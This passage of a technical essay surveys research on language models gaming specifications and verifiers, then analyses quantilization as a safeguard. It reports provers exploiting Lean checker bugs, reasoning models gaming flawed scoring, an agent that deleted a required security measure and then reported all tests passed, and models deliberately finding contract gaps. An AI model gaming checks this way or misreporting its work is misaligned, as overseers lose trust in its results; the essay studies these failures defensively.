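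| Counterfeit share of proofs that passed the old checks | 71% | 29% |

The counterfeit share is the fraction of proofs passing the old checks that failed the repaired ones. It is (999 − 286)/999 = 71% for the first model and (702 − 499)/702 = 29% for the second. The ratio of counterfeit to valid proofs was about six times as high for the first model as for the second. The first model also produced 213 fewer valid proofs, although many more of its proofs passed the old checks.

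This is close to a controlled experiment, because both models started from the same point and differed mainly in the check that supplied their rewards. Within 20 steps, training against the faulty check led to a much higher share of unwanted outputs than training against the repaired one. The team did not report the same counts for the step-80 model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the first model getting worse and how much from the second getting better. The remaining 29% may be behavior learned in the first 80 steps that 16 steps of retraining had not yet removed.

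A bug in Lean itself affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover that Ren and colleagues trained in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each round of reinforcement learning used 256 problems, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on PutnamBench, which has 658 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The larger model solved 49 of them when it wrote out its reasoning before the proof. When the models wrote proofs directly, the smaller one solved 23 and the larger one 16. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not solved even with written reasoning. The researchers called this "skill discovery by reinforcement learning" and pointed to an unusual technique that appeared often in the smaller model's proofs but not in the larger model's.

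Lean users soon found another explanation for some of these proofs. Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, that a particular combination of steps could hide that a proof was unfinished. The technique that Ren and colleagues had noticed was one way to trigger this bug. The bug was in Lean's front end, which processes a proof before the kernel checks it, and the affected proofs never reached the kernel. At least three of the claimed proofs depended on the bug, including two PutnamBench proofs by the smaller model.

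Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report the same three proofs in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* and note that Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug. They classify the bug separately from errors in theorem statements because the two need different repairs.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later measured how often the smaller model's accepted proofs depended on a hidden gap. They ran it on PutnamBench with independent samples and with a tree search, which uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to look next:

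| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent samples | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The invalid proofs made up a large part of the model's apparent success, but the counts cover only the finished model, so they don't show how often it wrote such proofs before reinforcement learning. The smaller model had already trained on proofs that Lean accepted in earlier rounds, so it could have started writing invalid proofs at that stage. Vamshi and Yang also do not attribute the differences between rows to the search method, and the counts are small.

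A search can find invalid proofs that faulty checking software accepts, even if the model was never trained against that software. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes a widely used interface to Lean that did not always pass proof steps to the kernel. The paper's prover, which searches for a proof one step at a time, found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. An accepted but invalid proof therefore does not by itself show that reinforcement learning taught the model to write it.

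Training does not always lead a model to an available bug, either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". But when Vamshi and Yang applied the same audit to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, another prover trained with reinforcement learning, they found no accepted proofs with hidden gaps. They also found none from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Kimina-Prover (trained to imitate its outputs). A loophole that never appears in a model's training samples earns no reward, so training cannot reinforce it.

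## More capable searchers and deliberate search for gaps

A more capable model is more likely to write the program the author wanted, which lowers the share of unintended solutions. It is also more likely to find requirements missing from the contract, which can raise that share.

To separate these effects, suppose that a model looks for a gap in the specification on a fraction g of its attempts and tries to do the job properly on the rest. An honest attempt produces an intended program that passes with probability a. An attempt to use a gap produces an unintended program that passes with probability e. Among accepted programs,

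odds of unintended to intended = [g / (1 − g)] × [e / a].

Skill affects a and e, while g is a matter of tendency. Some illustrative figures:

| Task and model | a | e | g | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, weaker model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Easy task, stronger model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Easy task, stronger model that looks for gaps more often | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
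| Hard task, weaker model | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1% | 83% |
| Hard task, stronger model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Hard task, stronger model that looks for gaps more often | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10% | 17% |

With g fixed, extra skill lowers the share if it raises honest success by a larger factor than success at using gaps. This is likely on hard tasks, where honest success has the most room to grow, and with crude gaps, which even a weak model can exploit almost every time it tries, for example by returning an empty list. Extra skill raises the share when honest success is already near 100% and the gap takes some ingenuity to exploit.

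The formula leaves out honest attempts that are wrong but still pass. These seem to explain most of the false positives in the unit-test experiments described earlier, where weaker models had a higher share of false positives.

### Reasoning models and flawed scoring rules

The best measurements of tendency come from tests and scoring rules rather than formal proofs. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want:

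- **Programming (two settings, easy and hard):** the model has three tries to pass a set of unit tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.
- **Data entry:** the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. The scoring script checks only that each summary exists and has the right format.
- **Sales:** the model has to record the day's confirmed sales. The one valid sale is too small to meet its quota, but it could also record sales that break the rules.
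- **Multiple choice (two settings):** the prompt states that a wrong answer, or a misaligned action, will earn the most points.
- **Customer service:** the model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and can leave the link out when a customer is angry.
- **Email:** the model can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better assistant.

All the leading models tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

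To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason. The second model gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often than the first. The increase was smallest for an OLMo model whose starting model had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the programming and data-entry settings. The training had included many coding problems, so the models may have learned similar tricks there, as some provers did with faulty Lean checkers.

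Part of the increase is due to greater ability, since the models without reasoning training often made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry to have any chance of gaming them.

These figures do not show that reasoning training raises the unintended share on ordinary tasks. In six of the eight settings, only an unintended action can earn the top score, so a is zero and the experiment measures only g × e there. The largest increase in the study was a model gaming the specification 2.7 times as often. Even with that increase, the unintended share would fall if training also made the model five times as likely to solve the task honestly.

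Reasoning effort had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high effort (2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for three of the models). All six gamed the specification more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming, so more reasoning can lead a model to reconsider a shortcut as well as to find one. In the sales setting, for example, extra effort made the Claude models less likely to record invalid sales but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort.

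A model's tendency to exploit gaps can change even if its skill does not. When the researchers told the models not to record invalid sales, the rate in that setting fell almost to zero. When they told the models to skip any data-entry task they could not complete, the rate there fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%. Similar instructions had less effect on the programming tasks. Developers also cannot write instructions this specific for gaps they don't know about.

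Newer models still game tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. In one case, an agent deleted a security measure that the description said to preserve, then reported that all tests passed. Like the benchmarks EvilGenie and SpecBench, *SpecGuard* covers coding environments that a model can game. Because honest work cannot pass a test that contradicts the task, the 81% measures the model's willingness and ability to cheat rather than the share of solutions that would be unintended on sound tasks.

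### Asking a model to find the gap

Deliberate search sets g to 1. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, measured how often it succeeds against a formal verifier. Agrawal took 12 programming-contest tasks with Verus contracts, weakened an output requirement in each, and asked four language models to write programs that satisfied the weakened contracts but did not do the tasks. Agrawal told the models in the prompt that the contract had a gap and gave them examples of wrong programs.

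An attempt succeeded only if the program verified under the weakened contract, failed to verify under the original one, and gave a wrong answer on at least one official test case. In one task, the program is given a year and has to find the next year with four different digits. Without the requirement that the answer be the smallest such year, a program could return 9876 every time and still verify, even though the right answer for 1987 is 2013.

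Each model had three sessions per task, or 144 sessions in all, with three attempts in each:

| How the model searched | Sessions that found a wrong program that verified |
|---|---|
| First attempt only | 38 (26%) |
| Three independent attempts | 85 (59%) |
| Three attempts, each shown the previous program but no results | 71 (49%) |
| Three attempts, each shown the previous program and its results | 39 (27%) |

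With independent attempts, the models found at least one unintended program for each of the 12 tasks, in 2 to 11 of 12 sessions depending on the task. Every model found such programs, and the differences between models were modest. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded most often, in 25 of its 36 sessions, and Qwen3-Coder-480B least often, in 18.

For seven tasks, Agrawal removed every requirement on the output from the contract, so a constant such as `true` could pass, and the models succeeded in 60% of sessions. They succeeded almost as often, in 58% of sessions, on the other five tasks, where the contract kept a meaningful requirement on the output. Some failures were just badly formed code, so these rates probably understate how easy the gaps were to find.

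Feedback from the compiler, verifier and tests more than halved the success rate, even though the prompt still asked for a wrong program. This feedback normally helps a model repair its code, and it seems to have steered models towards correct programs. A search that uses more information is therefore not always better at finding gaps. The result may be specific to Verus. In a small comparison in Dafny, Qwen3-Coder did slightly better with feedback, succeeding in 23 of 24 cases compared with 21 without it.

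A second experiment tested whether a model writes wrong programs even when nobody asks for them. Claude Sonnet 5 received a task description, the weakened contract and some test cases, and had to write a program that satisfied the contract and passed the tests. Over 16 tasks with three attempts each, 42 of the 48 programs verified under the weakened contract, but only 14 also verified under the original one. At least 28 of the 42, or 67%, therefore failed the original contract.

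Verus may fail to verify a correct program. But Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts when it had the original contract, so hard proofs probably explain few of the failures. Contrary to the argument's second premise, unintended programs were not rare on these contracts, even in ordinary use. The result also shows that a capable model does not always use a clear description to fill in what the contract leaves out.

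### Attacks on repaired specifications

Agrawal's contracts had gaps by design, but Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, attacked specifications that they had tried to make complete. They used language models to write specifications for 766 real software issues, in three formal languages and in structured English. For each specification, an agent then tried to write an implementation that verified but that a reader of the issue would call wrong. For the formal specifications, the verifier, not the agent, determined whether an attack had worked.

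Of 3,002 specifications, the attackers broke two, and two more attacks were inconclusive. About a quarter of the specifications were in English and had no verifier to run. The number of breaks is also low because the researchers sent specifications back for revision whenever an attack succeeded during development. The result therefore shows that repeated attack and repair can produce specifications that resist one more attack of the same kind, but not how often a first draft would survive.

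One repaired specification concerned a bug in the web framework Django, which sometimes left an object's identifier in memory after deleting the object from the database. An early version accepted two wrong programs. One looked up the database's running count of deletions before deleting anything, and the other returned a number from the database's records instead of the result of the deletion. In practice, both would need an extra database query that the fix is not supposed to make.

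The researchers rewrote the specification so that no program had permission to read those records, which ruled out every variant of the trick at once, instead of adding a rule against each program. They then tried 20 more programs. One could not be translated for the verifier, 18 failed verification, and one passed. That program cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the database refused. It also passed all the project's tests for the issue, so Ma and colleagues counted this unusual program as a correct alternative rather than a gap.

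If the attacks were independent and each had a 26% chance of success, as first attempts did against Agrawal's contracts, all 19 would fail about 0.3% of the time. The repaired specification was therefore probably much harder to exploit. But 19 failures cannot rule out a rare gap. If each attack had a 10% chance of success, all 19 would still fail 14% of the time.

First drafts did much worse in another experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix an issue, write its own specification of the fix, and prove that an implementation met it. A panel of language models later rejected 64% of these specifications. The most common fault was that the specification covered only part of the behavior the issue required, so an implementation could meet it regardless of how the rest behaved.

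Most of the corresponding fixes still passed the hidden tests. When the panel had rejected the specification, 22% of the fixes failed, compared with 2% when the panel had accepted it. Harder issues may explain some of the difference, and passing the tests does not prove that a fix is right. Even so, a gap in a specification often did no visible harm when the model was trying to fix the issue and had the issue and surrounding code to guide it.

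The agents also rarely tampered with the specifications they received. Across four runs of 500 issues each, they preserved at least 99.9% of the clauses. Only one submission altered a clause and still passed both the verifier and the tests.

### The generator-verifier game

A check can be very reliable for ordinary outputs and useless against a generator that looks for its gaps. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses this mathematically. Let β be the probability that the check accepts a correct output and α the probability that it accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

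odds that an accepted output is correct = odds before the check × β/α.

For the sorting contract, β is 1 and α is about 0.00043, so acceptance multiplies the odds of a true sort by about 2,300.

These values of α and β describe a generator whose wrong outputs follow the base distribution. In Aksu's game, the generator chooses its outputs after the check is fixed, to maximize the probability of acceptance. The relevant quantity is then α†, the highest acceptance probability that any generator of wrong outputs can achieve. If α† is as large as β, acceptance is no evidence that an output from such a generator is correct.

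A formal check normally returns the same result every time it runs on the same output. For a single task, α† is therefore 1 if the check accepts any wrong output, because a generator can produce that output every time, and 0 if it accepts none. The sorting contract accepts the empty list, so α† is 1 no matter how rarely an ordinary model writes the empty list. The multiplier β/α† then falls to 1 from about 2,300.

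Over a collection of tasks, α† is the proportion whose check accepts at least one wrong output. If 5% of contracts have such a gap and the generator knows every one, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by at most 20, even if it multiplies them by thousands for ordinary programs.

This is a worst case, and real searchers may fall short of it. Every contract in Agrawal's main experiment had a gap, so α† was 1, but single attempts succeeded only 26% of the time. That rate is still about 600 times α for the sorting contract.

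If a generator is optimized only to pass and can easily write a correct program, nothing favors a wrong one. The worst case becomes relevant when wrong programs that pass are easier to produce, when a second score favors them, or when someone deliberately searches for them.

Aksu argues that proof checkers are robust in this game because their false-acceptance rate is "bounded by soundness, independent of how the prover was chosen". This is true of outputs that violate the written specification, because a sound checker rejects them all. For these outputs, α† is 0 however hard the generator searches, which is an advantage over a learned scorer. But soundness does not limit α† for outputs that meet the specification without doing what its author wanted.

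Biyani and Dvijotham give a Lean example of this difference. Their system translates a task's description and its tests into Lean separately, then tries to prove that they conflict. Lean checks each proof, but in a manual audit of 60, only 52 were based on faithful translations. The other eight were valid proofs that did not establish a conflict in the original task.

More checks help only if they add new information. Aksu shows that each independent check multiplies the odds. For the sorting contract, a second proof checker would add nothing, but a test that runs the program on [3, 1, 2] and checks for [1, 2, 3] would reject a program that returns the empty list.

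Deliberate search makes a combination of checks less reliable, even if their errors are independent on ordinary outputs. If two checks each accept one in 1,000 wrong programs, and their errors are unrelated, about one in a million of an ordinary generator's wrong programs will pass both. A generator that searches for gaps needs to find only one such program, and can then submit it every time.

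## Quantilizing over verified outputs

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* to reduce the danger of always choosing the best-scoring output. It ranks outputs by a score and samples at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilizing as a formal version of "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

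### The bound

Suppose a model can write four sorting programs. From fastest to slowest, their probabilities are 0.01, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.50. If q = 0.1, the top fraction contains the first program's 0.01 and 0.09 from the second program's 0.19. Dividing these amounts by 0.1 gives the quantilizer a 10% chance of returning the first program and a 90% chance of returning the second, whereas a maximizer would always return the first.

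Let Q(o) be the probability that a quantilizer returns the output o. This is p(o)/q for outputs inside the top fraction, somewhat less for an output that straddles the boundary, and 0 for the rest. So for every output,

Q(o) ≤ p(o)/q.

Now let c(o) be the cost of returning o, where no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(o) and adding up over all outputs gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p.

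*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives two examples. Sampling from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the costs are.

The bound on a quantilizer's average cost, which is a multiple of the generator's average cost, requires costs to be non-negative. If half of a generator's outputs do 100 units of harm and the other half do 100 units of good, its average net cost is zero, and so is any multiple of it. But a quantilizer whose top fraction contains only harmful outputs has an average cost of 100.

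If c is 1 for unintended outputs and 0 for all others, the bound limits the probability of returning an unintended output to p(U)/q.

### Why the quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average score under the same guarantee. Suppose a developer knows only that costs are never negative, and wants the expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. A single output o might cost 1 and every other output 0. The base distribution's expected cost is then p(o), so the developer's method can return o with probability at most p(o)/q. The same reasoning applies to every output.

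Each output therefore has a maximum probability. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits by giving the highest-scoring output its maximum probability, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A developer who knows more about the costs can do better. For example, someone who realises that wrong sorting programs lose elements can add the missing line to the contract, which removes all of those programs at any q.

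### With only a pass/fail check

A formal check gives every output one of two scores, which we can write as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If q is at most p(V), the whole top fraction consists of passing outputs, all tied. Breaking the ties at random, in proportion to p, gives

Q(o) = p(o)/p(V)

for every passing output. This is p conditioned on V, which is also what a search returns if it draws until one candidate passes. *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), a research proposal, makes the general point that sampling from a reference distribution, on condition that the score reaches a threshold, is a form of quantilizing.

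Quantilizing adds nothing to plain sampling here. For the sorting contract, the unintended share is 0.1% whether q is 0.3 or 0.001. If q is larger than p(V), the quantilizer also returns some failures. With q = 0.5, about 40% of its programs fail the check, and discarding them gives the same distribution.

The rule for ties matters, though. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a definition that allows tied outputs to be in any order. If a developer puts the shortest programs first, length acts as a second score, and if the wrong sorts are the shortest, a quantilizer with q = 0.0003 returns only wrong sorts.

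Quantilizing is also stricter than *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A search that only has to return some accepted program could always choose one that returns the empty list. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 can return a wrong sort at most 0.1% of the time, because the model writes one with probability 0.0003, and 0.0003 / 0.3 = 0.001.

Quantilizing over a pass/fail check therefore helps because the developer doesn't rank outputs by a second score, train the generator against the check, or ask it to look for gaps. Quantilizing can't undo any of these afterwards, because its bound is relative to whichever generator supplies the samples. For the LongCat model that continued training against the faulty checks, a proof sampled from the accepted ones would still be counterfeit 71% of the time.

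### With a second score

A developer who cares about speed can quantilize in two stages. The first stage keeps only the programs that pass the check, and the second samples from the fastest fraction q of those. The bound on unintended programs becomes

P(the returned program is unintended) ≤ p(U) / (q p(V)).

For the sorting contract:

| Fraction sampled from | Maximum chance of an unintended program | Share of accepted programs that the returned one beats on speed, on average |
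|---|---|---|
| All accepted programs (q = 1) | 0.1% | 50% |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 95% |
| q = 0.01 | 10% | 99.5% |
| q = 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Only the fastest (q approaches 0) | 100% | nearly 100% |

The chance reaches these maximums if every unintended program runs faster than every true sort. Quantilizing at q = 0.001 gives almost no protection, because the top fraction is about the size of the unintended share and shortcuts can fill it. If only one unintended program in ten is a real shortcut, the chance at q = 0.01 is about 1% instead of 10%.

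Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 moves the returned program up 45 percentage points in the speed ranking, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 4.5 more. Each step raises the risk tenfold. Most of the benefit of ranking is therefore available at low risk, unless the fastest true sorts are far better than the other fast ones.

Quantilizing also limits the probability of good outputs. In the earlier example, where one accepted program in 100,000 was an intended program that beat every shortcut, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return that program only about once in 10,000 runs. For a problem like AlphaEvolve's touching spheres, where the score is the goal itself, quantilizing would give up the best results without improving safety.

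### Quantilizing with a finite sample

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety and related subjects, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models make it easier to build, because a developer can draw as many samples from the base distribution as the budget allows:

1. Draw candidates from p until m of them have passed the check.
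2. Rank these m programs by the second score.
3. Return one at random from the top qm.

The bound holds exactly for this procedure, even though m is finite. On average, m × p(U)/p(V) of the accepted programs are unintended, and each has at most a 1/(qm) chance of being returned. Multiplying the two cancels m and gives p(U)/(q p(V)).

Step 3 needs at least one program in the top fraction, so m must be at least 1/q. Each accepted program takes 1/p(V) draws on average, so the procedure needs at least about 1/(q p(V)) draws. For the sorting contract, that is 33 draws for q = 0.1 and 333 for q = 0.01. For the hard task from the discussion of sampling, where p(V) was 0.000011, even q = 0.1 takes about 900,000 draws.

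At the minimum, with m = 10 and q = 0.1, the procedure simply returns the fastest of ten accepted programs. Choosing the best of a small number is therefore already a crude quantilizer. The two methods differ once the budget grows. If shortcuts are always fastest:

| Accepted programs (m) | Average number of draws | Chance of a wrong program if the fastest wins | Chance if one of the fastest tenth wins at random |
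|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 333 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3,330 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 33,300 | nearly 100% | 1% |

A larger budget still helps the quantilizer a little. With m = 10, the returned program is faster than 91% of accepted programs on average, and with m = 1,000 it is faster than 95%. But the extra search no longer makes a wrong program more likely.

If good programs are too rare to find by sampling, a developer might train a model to imitate a quantilizer. Kolb proposes to do this by capping the reward, so that outputs above a threshold receive little or no extra reward. This could work because, by the earlier result for training with a KL penalty, the optimum approaches the base distribution conditioned on reaching the cap as the penalty weakens. However, a network trained on many tasks may not reach that optimum. *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposes experiments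 but reports none.

### Penalizing unusual outputs instead

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same problem by subtracting a penalty from each output's score instead of changing how outputs are sampled. The penalty should be small for typical samples and large for atypical ones, so that a strange output with a very high score no longer ranks first.

This depends on having a good measure of what is typical. The probability of the text itself can be a very poor measure for programs, because the same program can be written with many variable names and loop arrangements. Suppose the 0.30 probability of a true sort is spread evenly over 100,000 texts, and the 0.0003 probability of a wrong program is spread evenly over only ten short texts. Each true sort then has a probability of 0.000003, and each wrong program has a probability of 0.00003. The most probable text that passes the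 check is therefore a wrong program, even though 999 in 1,000 accepted programs are true sorts. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a trained function to detect unusual outputs, which may avoid this problem.

Carey objects more generally to choosing the output with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the base distribution. This method can put all its probability on an output that the base distribution almost never produces, so there may be no limit on the hidden loss. A quantilizer can't do this, because it never gives an output more than 1/q times its base probability.

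### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

Carey studied quantilizers that learn from human demonstrations. In this setting, an action's true value is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden reward, which the designer left out. Carey assumed that the demonstrations do reasonably well on the hidden reward, averaging at least −k, and asked which strategy has the best guaranteed performance over all hidden rewards that meet this condition.

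| What the hidden reward can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Arbitrarily bad, but no better than some limit | Quantilizing |
| Arbitrarily good, but no worse than some limit | Imitating or maximizing, depending on the numbers |
| Arbitrarily good or bad | Imitating |

In the first case, if the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

its average explicit reward − k/q.

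The sorting example fits this case because speed overstates the value of a wrong program but doesn't understate the value of one that actually sorts. In the second case, the designer can either maximize and accept the worst possible hidden loss, or imitate and lose at most k on average. In the third, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because any departure from the demonstrations might make a terrible action more common or a wonderful one rarer.

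Carey tested the idea in three simulated environments, each with an explicit reward that invited gaming:

- **Mountain Car:** a car has to climb out of a valley as fast as possible, but the explicit reward is how far to the right it is. The agent trained to maximize this reward stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish line.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the explicit reward is how far it leans forward. The maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over.
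- **Video Pinball:** the explicit reward is the game's score, but the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent used the trick.

The demonstrations were recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build a quantilizer, Carey kept the recordings with the highest explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey trained the imitation baseline on all the recordings.

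The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizing agent in all three environments. In Hopper, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings also did substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers that used larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

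The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one environment where the hidden reward is never positive. Carey notes two sources of error that the theorems don't account for: the networks saw only a sample of human play, and they imitated the selected recordings imperfectly. The second error disappears when a developer quantilizes over programs by sampling, because the returned program comes directly from the generator. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the dangers of maximizing than about how well a quantilizer over verified programs would work.

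### Choosing q

Carey's guarantee can be used to choose q for the sorting example. Suppose the value of a program rises evenly with its place in the speed ranking, from 0 for the slowest accepted program to 1 for the fastest, and that returning a wrong program costs an additional 10. Then k = 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. A quantilizer's average place in the ranking is 1 − q/2, so its guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

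which is highest when q = √(2k) = 0.14. The guarantee is then 0.86, compared with 0.49 for plain sampling and −9 for a search that always returns the fastest of a very large number of programs. If a wrong program costs 500 or more, the best q is 1 and the developer should not rank by speed at all.

The developer doesn't know the unintended share and has to estimate it. Suppose someone inspects 300 random accepted programs and finds that all of them do what the author wanted. With 95% confidence, the unintended share is below 1%. To keep the chance of returning an unintended program below 5%, q must then be at least 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Inspecting 3,000 programs without finding a bad one would lower the limit on the share to 0.1% and allow q = 0.02. The inspection has to sample accepted programs at random rather than take the top-ranked ones, because the bound depends on the unintended share in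 the base distribution.

In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor connects q to errors in the score. Suppose the score overestimates the true value by at most k on average over the base distribution, and we don't know where the errors are. The strategy with the highest guaranteed value is then a quantilizer for some q, and it should act only if that value is positive. In the sorting example, if a wrong program causes a loss of 1,000, even plain sampling has a guaranteed value of −0.5, so returning no program would be safer.

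In 2023, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen developed this into a method for setting q. Gillen's agent has a learned estimate of how good each plan is, with some uncertainty. A test on held-out examples gives an upper limit on the estimate's average error for ordinary plans. If the measure of error is never negative, multiplying that limit by 1/q gives an upper limit on the average error for the plans the agent would choose. The agent then picks the distribution over plans with the highest guaranteed value, assuming the errors are as unfavorable as this limit allows. A more accurate estimate therefore justifies a smaller q.

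In Gillen's toy examples, the result is often exactly a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans, because the estimates there are too noisy. In practice, a measured error also helps by giving developers a reason for their choice of q. If they set it by judgment, they will always be tempted to lower it a little for better results.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) sets a similar limit by counting corrupt states, which report a false reward. Its quantilizing agent picks at random among states whose reported reward is at least some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and 4 of the 100 states that meet this threshold are corrupt, with a true reward of 0, the average true reward is still at least 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864. A maximizer might settle in one of the four corrupt states. According to the paper, the quantilizing agent may give up a lot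 of reported reward in exchange for more true reward.

All these methods assume that the designer knows how often the score is wrong but not where. Gillen and others argue in *AISC team report* (2023) that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal would have no reason not to maximize. For example, a developer who could tell how likely each program was to be wrong could subtract the expected harm from its score and choose the program with the highest total. A sort that finishes before it could have read its input would then rank much lower.

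### Policies that are mild by proof

Quantilizing makes the choice among verified outputs milder. A specification could instead require the outputs themselves to be mild, so that even the strongest search would be safe. Nate Soares of MIRI raised this possibility in a comment on a plan by the researcher known as Davidad.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* introduces a plan in which many people build a formal model of the world together, and an AI system searches for a strategy that people can interpret and verify before anyone carries it out. Soares illustrates the plan with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The theorem would be that a policy very probably does this and has no other major effect, under every model in a large set of world models. A policy that relies on a harmful side effect should fail verification, because the harm would occur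 in at least one of those models.

Soares notes that a search capable of finding such a policy would also put the theorem under adversarial pressure. Soares expects that if the approach works, there is a much smaller example in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem optimize in some new and milder way. According to Soares, Davidad seemed to agree and planned to demonstrate one.

Taylor's bound suggests what one such theorem might look like. Suppose a policy chooses its actions at random, and let π(a) be the probability that it takes action a. The specification could require

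π(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a,

where p(a) is the action's probability under a base distribution that people trust. Any policy that comes with a valid proof of this statement has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's, no matter how the search found it. A search for the highest-scoring policy that passes would return a quantilizer.

The sorting contract could not contain such a requirement, because you can't tell from a single program's text whether someone drew it at random or picked it on purpose. A randomized policy contains its own probabilities, so a proof can cover them, but the proof also has to cover p. That is manageable if p is a small table of actions, but much harder if p is a language model with billions of parameters.

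## Where quantilizing fails, and what else limits the shift

A quantilizer limits how much more often it returns an unintended output than the base distribution does. This limit helps little if the base distribution usually produces unintended outputs, if small risks add up over many tasks, or if the model supplying the samples is no longer the one people trusted.

### Tasks with few or no intended outputs

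Sampling until one program passes is the most cautious form of quantilizing, but it still returns an unintended program 91% of the time on the hard task from the discussion of sampling. Getting an accepted program takes about 91,000 draws, and getting an intended one takes about a million. If the developer also ranks the accepted programs by speed, the bound on the chance of an unintended program becomes useless because it can exceed 100%. At q = 0.5, for example, it is 182%.

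With the values used earlier to choose q, where a wrong program carries a penalty of 10, Carey's guarantee for plain sampling on the hard task is 0.5 − 10 × 0.91 = −8.6, so the developer should return nothing.

A misstated theorem is worse still. It has no intended proof, so no choice of q can help.

### Many small risks

For the sorting contract, plain sampling returns a wrong program 0.1% of the time. Over 1,000 independent tasks with the same risk, the chance of at least one wrong program is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If the developer quantilizes at q = 0.1 and shortcuts are always fastest, the risk per task is 1%, and at least one wrong program is almost certain. Keeping the overall chance below 5% would require a risk of about 0.005% per task. No choice of q achieves that, since even plain sampling (q = 1) leaves a risk twenty times as high.

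How much this matters depends on how the harms combine. If each wrong program does its own separate damage, the expected damage from 1,000 programs quantilized at q = 0.1 is at most ten times that from 1,000 ordinary ones. But suppose harm occurs only when a program and its backup are both wrong, and plain sampling produces such a pair once in a million times. Quantilizing each program can raise this to once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, because the factor of ten applies twice.

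MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in environments with finitely many states. It also gives an efficient algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. But the extension assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others, so it doesn't cover cases like the backup.

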